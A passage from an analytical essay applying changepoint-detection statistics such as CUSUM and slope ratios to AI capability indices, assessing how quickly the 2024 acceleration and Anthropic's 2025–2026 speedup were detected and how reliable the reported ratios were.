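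The line's starting point matters even more. A monitor in 2024 would have had no reason to begin the line at GPT-4 Turbo in April. Suppose it begins at GPT-4 in March 2023 instead, with the same slope. GPT-4 was well ahead of the trend at its release, and the record then rose by less than 2 points in 13 months. The line reaches 138.2 by September 2024, so o1-mini falls below it. The sum is 0.7 after o1 in December and 1.2 after Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The alarm comes only with o3 on 16 April 2025, a year after the change and seven months later than in the table.

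The earlier edition of the index changes the run in the opposite direction. It dates the Gemini 1.5 Pro score to May 2024, which brings the sum to 1.5 that month, and the alarm comes in September whichever of OpenAI's two models the analyst uses. If the score belongs to September, the sum was high in May because of a wrong date.

### Choosing when to test

Each full evaluation takes money and staff time, so an evaluator may have to choose which models to test. In 2011 Taposh Banerjee and Venugopal Veeravalli studied this problem by adding a constraint to Shiryaev's Bayesian problem, in which the change has a probability ρ of happening before each observation. The monitor must keep the average number of observations taken before the change below a chosen limit.

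Their rule saves effort by skipping observations when a change is improbable. It has two thresholds for p, the probability that the change has already happened. The monitor raises the alarm if p is above the upper threshold, tests the next observation if p is between the two, and skips the next observation if p is below the lower one. While the monitor skips, p still rises, because the change may have come in the meantime, and testing resumes when p reaches the lower threshold. For example, with ρ = 1% and a lower threshold of 5%, if a disappointing result brings p down to 0.5%, the monitor skips the next five observations.

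Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that when false alarms are kept very rare, the average delay is, to first order, the same as if the monitor had taken every observation. After a change, the evidence soon lifts p above the lower threshold and mostly keeps it there, so skipping observations adds only a limited amount to the delay. That amount is negligible when the whole delay is long. They later designed a version of CUSUM that needs no prior. It lets the sum fall below zero after evidence against a change and skips observations while the sum climbs back at a fixed rate.

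With four results a year, even a limited extra delay matters. Five skipped quarterly results cover fifteen months, which is longer than the entire delay for the accelerations above. The theory is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test than whether to test. An evaluator could give each new model a short test and save the long, expensive one for models that follow a surprising result.

Evaluators can use earlier results to decide whether to skip a model, because skipping leaves all the gamblers' stakes unchanged and the bets remain fair. The bets are no longer fair if the decision depends on the result the model is likely to get. For example, if evaluators skip a model because its developer's own benchmarks look unimpressive, the scores they collect will be too high on average, and false alarms will be more frequent than the threshold implies.

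In the slope formula, m and σ appear only in the ratio σ²/m. Apart from the wait for the next result, four tests a year with σ = 2 therefore provide as much evidence as one a year with σ = 1. Fewer, more accurate tests are the better choice if halving σ costs less than four times as much per test. Running more tests or more accurate ones does not shorten the delay much if most of the scatter comes from irregular progress.

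### More accurate tests

Halving σ on the ECI reduces the nine-month delay to about six months. For the time horizon, adding harder tasks would help most. If this brought the standard deviation for the best models back from 0.9 to 0.5 doublings, it would shorten the delay by nearly six months. Better measurements of how long tasks take humans would help less. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%, so removing it would shorten the delay by about 8%, or one month out of eleven.

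METR added harder tasks in November 2026, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful. A task that every model fails is as uninformative for monitoring as a saturated one until some models begin to succeed.

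Better statistics can also extract more information from the same tests. Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow for the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, predicted success on held-out data better than METR's straight-line method did. Their main benefit for a monitor is preventing false signs of acceleration caused by the scale.

### Results from unreleased models

Companies finish training models months before releasing them, and some models are never released. A monitor with access to unreleased models gets more results and gets them earlier. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models in the assessment, which finished training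 in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026.

METR compared progress before and after October 2025, so these three results come roughly nine, eleven and twelve months after the supposed change. The evidence from each result grows with the square of the time since the change, so together they provide nearly three times as much evidence as results at three, six and nine months would.

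The estimated rate after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, up from 1.7 times in Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR attributed the difference to its data on newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The extra results also help to distinguish a jump from a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers it valid to read the results from public models alone as a single jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model of spring 2026, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. He thinks that reading fails once the internal models are included.

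The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the alarm. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The results also describe only one company, whose progress may speed up because it is catching up with a competitor while the overall frontier moves at its usual rate.

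### Independent measures

If two measures have independent errors, their log likelihood ratios add, so two equally informative series are as good as one series with twice as many results. For the rise from 8 to 15 points a year, using both would reduce the delay from about nine months to about seven. Running a separate CUSUM test on each series and reporting the first alarm from either is worse, because the false alarms also add up. Two independent tests that each give one false alarm every ten years would together give one every five years.

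The ECI and the time horizon are only partly independent because they measure many of the same models. If one laboratory has an unusually good year, both will rise. Measures of everyday work may differ more from these two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

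Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data, that the length of task an agent can complete with 80% success has grown far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. A rough calculation shows how this can be true even if the 50% horizon is growing quickly. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two success rates in each month gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 51 minutes to 133 in seven months, or 2.6 times, but an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are extrapolations far below the shortest tasks in the data, so only the contrast is worth taking seriously. The curve has become flatter, so agents have improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

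A monitor who chose between the 50% and 80% horizons after seeing these numbers could report either a rapid advance or almost none. To keep the stated false alarm rate, the monitor has to choose the measure in advance or combine both in a single statistic. Researchers may also give agents harder work of the same estimated length as the agents improve, and the success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

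## How accelerations in AI progress were found in 2025 and 2026

Analysts reported two accelerations in AI progress in 2025 and 2026. The first began in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and affected the best models generally. The second was in Anthropic's models, which have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as before. A monitor with four results a year should detect a doubling in the rate of progress within about nine months, but the reports came about twenty months after the first acceleration began and thirteen months after the second. None of the published methods was a stopping rule with a chosen average run length, although one group measured how often its method raised false alarms.

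### Simulated accelerations and the break of 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the ECI and tested how soon it could reveal an acceleration. They simulated AI models whose ability rose steadily until a certain year and faster after it, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They generated scores from these with random noise, estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone, and fitted two straight lines to the abilities of the best models, placing the break where the fit was closest. If the second slope exceeded the first by more than a set factor, they counted the acceleration as detected.

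With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times it, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 expected from the formula for a change of slope, in which the delay is proportional to σ^(2/3). Detection was also 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

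The size of the acceleration affected the detection delay much less than the formula predicts. If the rate quadruples instead of doubling, the excess over the old rate is three times as large, which should cut the delay by about half. In the simulations, a fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. One possible reason is that a two-line fit needs several models after the break to estimate the second slope, however steep it is.

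Detecting an acceleration within three months usually means accepting more false alarms. Suppose results arrive monthly with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, and the rate of progress rises from 8 to 16 points a year. After three months the log likelihood ratio averages only 0.8, so the scores are typically about twice as probable with the acceleration as without it. A method that raises an alarm on so little evidence will also raise many false ones, unless its data are much less noisy than in this example.

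Ho and colleagues tested the method for false alarms by running it on simulated series with no acceleration. It reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as probable after a doubling as without one. That is about as much evidence as the single 6.5-point gain provided in the quarterly index example. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further, as Spiegelhalter and Best did for CUSUM alarms about doctors. They call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better.

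On the real scores of 179 AI models, the method puts the break in April 2024. The slope rises from 0.352 units a year before the break to 0.689 after it, or from roughly 8 to 16 points a year on the ECI's scale. This acceleration of 1.95 times is just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had chosen, so it did not count as a detection.

The threshold ratio of 2 was too high for detecting a doubling. After a true doubling, the estimated ratio settles around 2 as data accumulate, so it falls below the threshold about half the time, however long the series. Page's test avoids this problem by setting its reference value halfway between the old mean and the new one. For a doubling, the equivalent ratio would be 1.5, but the lower threshold would cause more false alarms unless the method waited for more data.

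Ho and colleagues published their result in December 2025. As support, they cite METR researchers, who noticed earlier in 2025 that the doubling time of the time horizon might have fallen from seven months to four during 2024.

### Break dates and jumps

In its own break analysis, Epoch AI used scores up to 17 December 2025 and found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024. It compares this with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dates to October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the date for the ECI and one month before the date for the time horizon.

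A fitted break can appear earlier than its cause if the fitted lines have to meet. Suppose progress runs at 8 points a year until September 2024, jumps by 3 points when reasoning models arrive, and then runs at 15 points a year. If the later line is extended backwards, the 3-point gap shrinks by 7 points a year, so the lines cross 3/7 of a year, or about five months, before the jump. The fit would then date the acceleration to April instead of September.

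This makes the break date a poor starting point for measuring detection delay. If the change came with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, nobody could have detected it that summer, and Ho and colleagues reported it fifteen months after it happened, not twenty.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) compared how well eight curves predict later results. The curves included a straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, a line with a possible break, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

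They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. On the first three, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the analysts could not determine the growth rate precisely.

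A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML V2. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may therefore not have accelerated as much. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and a baseline that short can hide a real change, however many results follow it.

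Predicting later scores from earlier ones is closer to a monitor's task than fitting a break to the whole series. The analysts also chose the six-month horizon in advance. They repeated the comparison with scores interpolated for every day so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

They did not estimate a false-alarm rate. To check the ranking, they dropped single observations or blocks of data and looked at whether a different curve ranked first. They describe this check as approximate and not a formal test. It doesn't measure how often an accelerating curve would rank first if progress were steady, which could happen by chance because five of the eight curves can bend upward but not downward. Simulating steady progress, as Ho and colleagues did, would provide that rate.

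### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic monitors its own progress with the AECI. It divides the growth rate after a chosen date by the growth rate before that date, and its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning.

The ratio of growth after the break to growth before it depends strongly on the date chosen for the break. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave growth of 15.5 points a year before and 28.8 after, a ratio of 1.86. A break at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, gave 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

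A recent break date makes the ratio unreliable because an error in the newest score has a large effect on a slope measured over two months. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope's standard error is 2 divided by a sixth of a year, or 12 points a year. A steady rate of 15 points a year would then look like 30 or more for about one new model in nine, even if the old trend were known exactly. With the break six months back, the standard error is only 4 points a year, and this would happen for about one model in 11,000. An analyst who can choose between the two dates after seeing the score has a false-alarm rate at least as high as with the two-month date alone.

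The next result was evidence against an acceleration. Anthropic fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos scored 5.8 points above this line, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only 1.0 point above it. The slope ratio didn't include Opus 4.7 because it didn't beat Mythos. Leaving out results below the record removes evidence against an acceleration, though Anthropic did report this score.

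Anthropic continued to publish estimates of the speedup. According to thezvi, it reported a speedup of 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. Including METR's November assessment, nearly the same series was examined at least four times within seven months. If each examination had been an ordinary 5% test, the chance of at least one false positive would be between 8% and 14%, the figures Pocock calculated for two and five tests. None of them was such a test, and Anthropic never published a rule for how often its warning should go off when the rate of progress is steady.

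### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's evidence before it measured the acceleration itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

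According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied on internal research evaluations and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which was public, so outsiders could not check much of this evidence.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Its private report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible in the report that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

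In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

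No measurement in 2026 was accurate enough to show whether Anthropic was above or below a ratio of 2. METR's later 95% interval for the AECI ratio implies a standard error of about 16%. With an error that large, an estimate would be above 2 about 15% of the time if the true ratio were 1.7, and below 2 about 38% of the time if it were 2.1. A company that has to act once it crosses a threshold needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell whether it has crossed it. For example, acting whenever the estimate reaches 1.7 would catch most true doublings, but it would sometimes trigger action before the true ratio reached 2.

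### METR's November assessment

METR published its own measurement on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Brinsa reports that METR had the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

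The main result is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team also thought, based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

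Judging by the published interval, chance errors in the scores are unlikely to explain the whole increase. On a logarithmic scale, 1.9 is about four standard errors above 1, too far for the few earlier looks at the data to account for it. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of difficulty among the tasks. When METR varied its assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The scale can matter more than the noise, as with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's task lengths.

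The old rate is uncertain too. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an old rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate were 18, the ratio would be 1.6.

METR got a lower ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

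Readers can't resolve these questions for themselves because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which is about 100 pages long. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### A jump at Mythos or a faster rate

A single jump and a lasting acceleration call for different plans. A jump of 6 points would put Anthropic about five months ahead of its old schedule, and that lead would stay the same. If the rate of progress had doubled, the lead would grow by a year every year.

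The two were nearly impossible to tell apart in April. The table gives the distance above the old trend under three readings, assuming an old rate of 15 points a year. In the first, the rate rises to 29 points a year in October 2025. In the second, the AECI jumps by 5.8 points at Mythos and then continues at the old rate. The third combines the same jump with a rate 1.63 times the old one. That factor comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope of this size fitted METR's graph well.

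| Date | Faster rate from October 2025 | Jump at Mythos only | Jump at Mythos, then 1.63 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| October 2026 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 10.5 |

In April, the first two readings differ by about 1 point, less than the likely error in one score, but by October they differ by 8 points. This is why the unreleased models from July to October mattered so much to METR's case against a jump alone, which thezvi and dprkay both accept.

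The third reading is harder to rule out because it differs from the first by only 3.5 points in October. It would also explain the date of the break. If two fitted lines had to meet, a jump of 5.8 points followed by an extra 9.5 points a year would put the crossing about seven months before Mythos, around September 2025. On this reading, the speedup after Mythos is real but closer to 1.6 than to 1.9.

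The unreleased models may also not all be independent evidence. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. He thinks each pair consists of two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the two results in each pair share most of their errors and provide little more evidence than one result.

A new model at Anthropic's largest size would help separate the first and third readings. Mythos is in a larger size class than Opus, so part of its jump may come from size. Comparing only models of the same class would remove that part.

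### Evidence from real research tasks

The AECI measures tasks that are easy to specify and grade, and METR acknowledged that it might therefore exaggerate real improvement. Naam argues that benchmarks in general have this bias, because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. His evidence includes the slow growth of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks. Between June and October 2026, that horizon also lagged far behind the AI 2027 forecast.

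This evidence weakens the inference from "Anthropic's benchmark scores rise twice as fast" to "Anthropic's models become useful twice as fast", but it doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. It comes from OpenAI, and Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released figures of the same quality. Four months is also a short time to measure a change of rate. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on public models, and they state in its title that research-related capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

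Revenue is another measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic's revenue grew at an 81-fold annualised rate in the first three months of 2026. Part of that growth came from taking customers from OpenAI, which isn't a gain for AI as a whole. Todd's test was whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year once it accounted for most of the industry's revenue, and he expected to need another three to six months of data to tell.

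### Where the time went

| Analysis | Date of the change | Date of the report | Lag | Check against false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 months | Simulations, with 38% false positives |
| Epoch AI, break in the ECI | April 2024 | No earlier than 17 December 2025 | At least 20 months | Interval for the fitted rate |
| Epoch AI, eight curves | About September 2024 | 16 April 2026 | 19 months | Ranking repeated with data left out |
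| Anthropic, slope ratio at Mythos | November 2025 or February 2026 | April 2026 | Two to five months | Two break dates compared |
| METR, AECI | October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | 13 months | 95% interval for score errors, other assumptions tried |

Slow data account for less than half of the lag in detecting the 2024 acceleration. With quarterly results and one false alarm allowed every ten years, the calculated delay was nine months, which would have put the alarm in January 2025. The CUSUM exercise, which had the benefit of hindsight, put it in September or December 2024. The remaining lag of about eleven months arose mainly because nobody had yet built the index. Ho and colleagues had to develop the method and collect the scores before they could look for a break. Someone monitoring the ECI today would not face that part of the delay.

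If the AECI has the same scatter as the ECI, the slope formula gives Anthropic a detection delay of about six months for a rise from 15 to 29 points a year. Counting from October 2025, that leads to April 2026, the month of Mythos. So at about the predicted time, Anthropic had enough evidence to say that its old trend no longer fitted. It needed another three to six months of unreleased models to show that the change was more than a jump.

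Reporting accounted for the rest of the delay. Anthropic's private report in August included an indicator of 1.97, while the public version still gave less than 2. METR published the higher estimate in November, a week after its work at Anthropic ended. Outsiders learned of it about three months after the company had the figures.

Detecting the acceleration from the public record alone would have taken even longer. If METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers is right, the rate rose from about 15 to 21 points a year. The formula gives a delay of ten months for a change of that size, which would put the alarm in August 2026. Yet Epoch's trend in the best public scores has stayed at 14 points a year since September 2024.

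### What caused the acceleration at Anthropic

A changepoint test can show that the rate rose, but not why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this figure was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

These two judgments are consistent only if the contribution of other factors shrank as AI's grew, or if the rate of growth kept rising during the year. In the first case, growth could have followed a straight line since October 2025, with Anthropic gaining about 14 extra points a year throughout, of which AI assistance supplied about 11 by October 2026 and other factors about 3. In the second case, the straight line is only an average.

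After the assessment appeared, nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that he opened that year. He separated the ECI by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, visible in the public scores. Each company's rate roughly doubled once and then stayed steady. He therefore suggests that the second break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic.

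In his account, the best public scores show no second acceleration because Anthropic was catching up with a rate that OpenAI had already reached. This fits less well with METR's interviews and internal data, which METR considered consistent with AI assistance doubling the pace of progress. But most of that evidence isn't public, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

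Measures of individual productivity don't settle whether AI progress accelerated either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Faster coding may also not speed up research proportionally, because an experiment that takes an hour to write instead of two days may still have to wait a week for computing time.

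Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as promising a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy. He defended the redactions, saying that details of the cause were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

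Later scores may help to distinguish between the explanations. After a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's progress should stay linear at the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the rate should rise again. With quarterly results, a rise from 29 to 40 points a year would take about seven months to detect, and a second doubling of the rate would take less than four. Both estimates assume that the present rate is known, but METR's interval for it is still wide.
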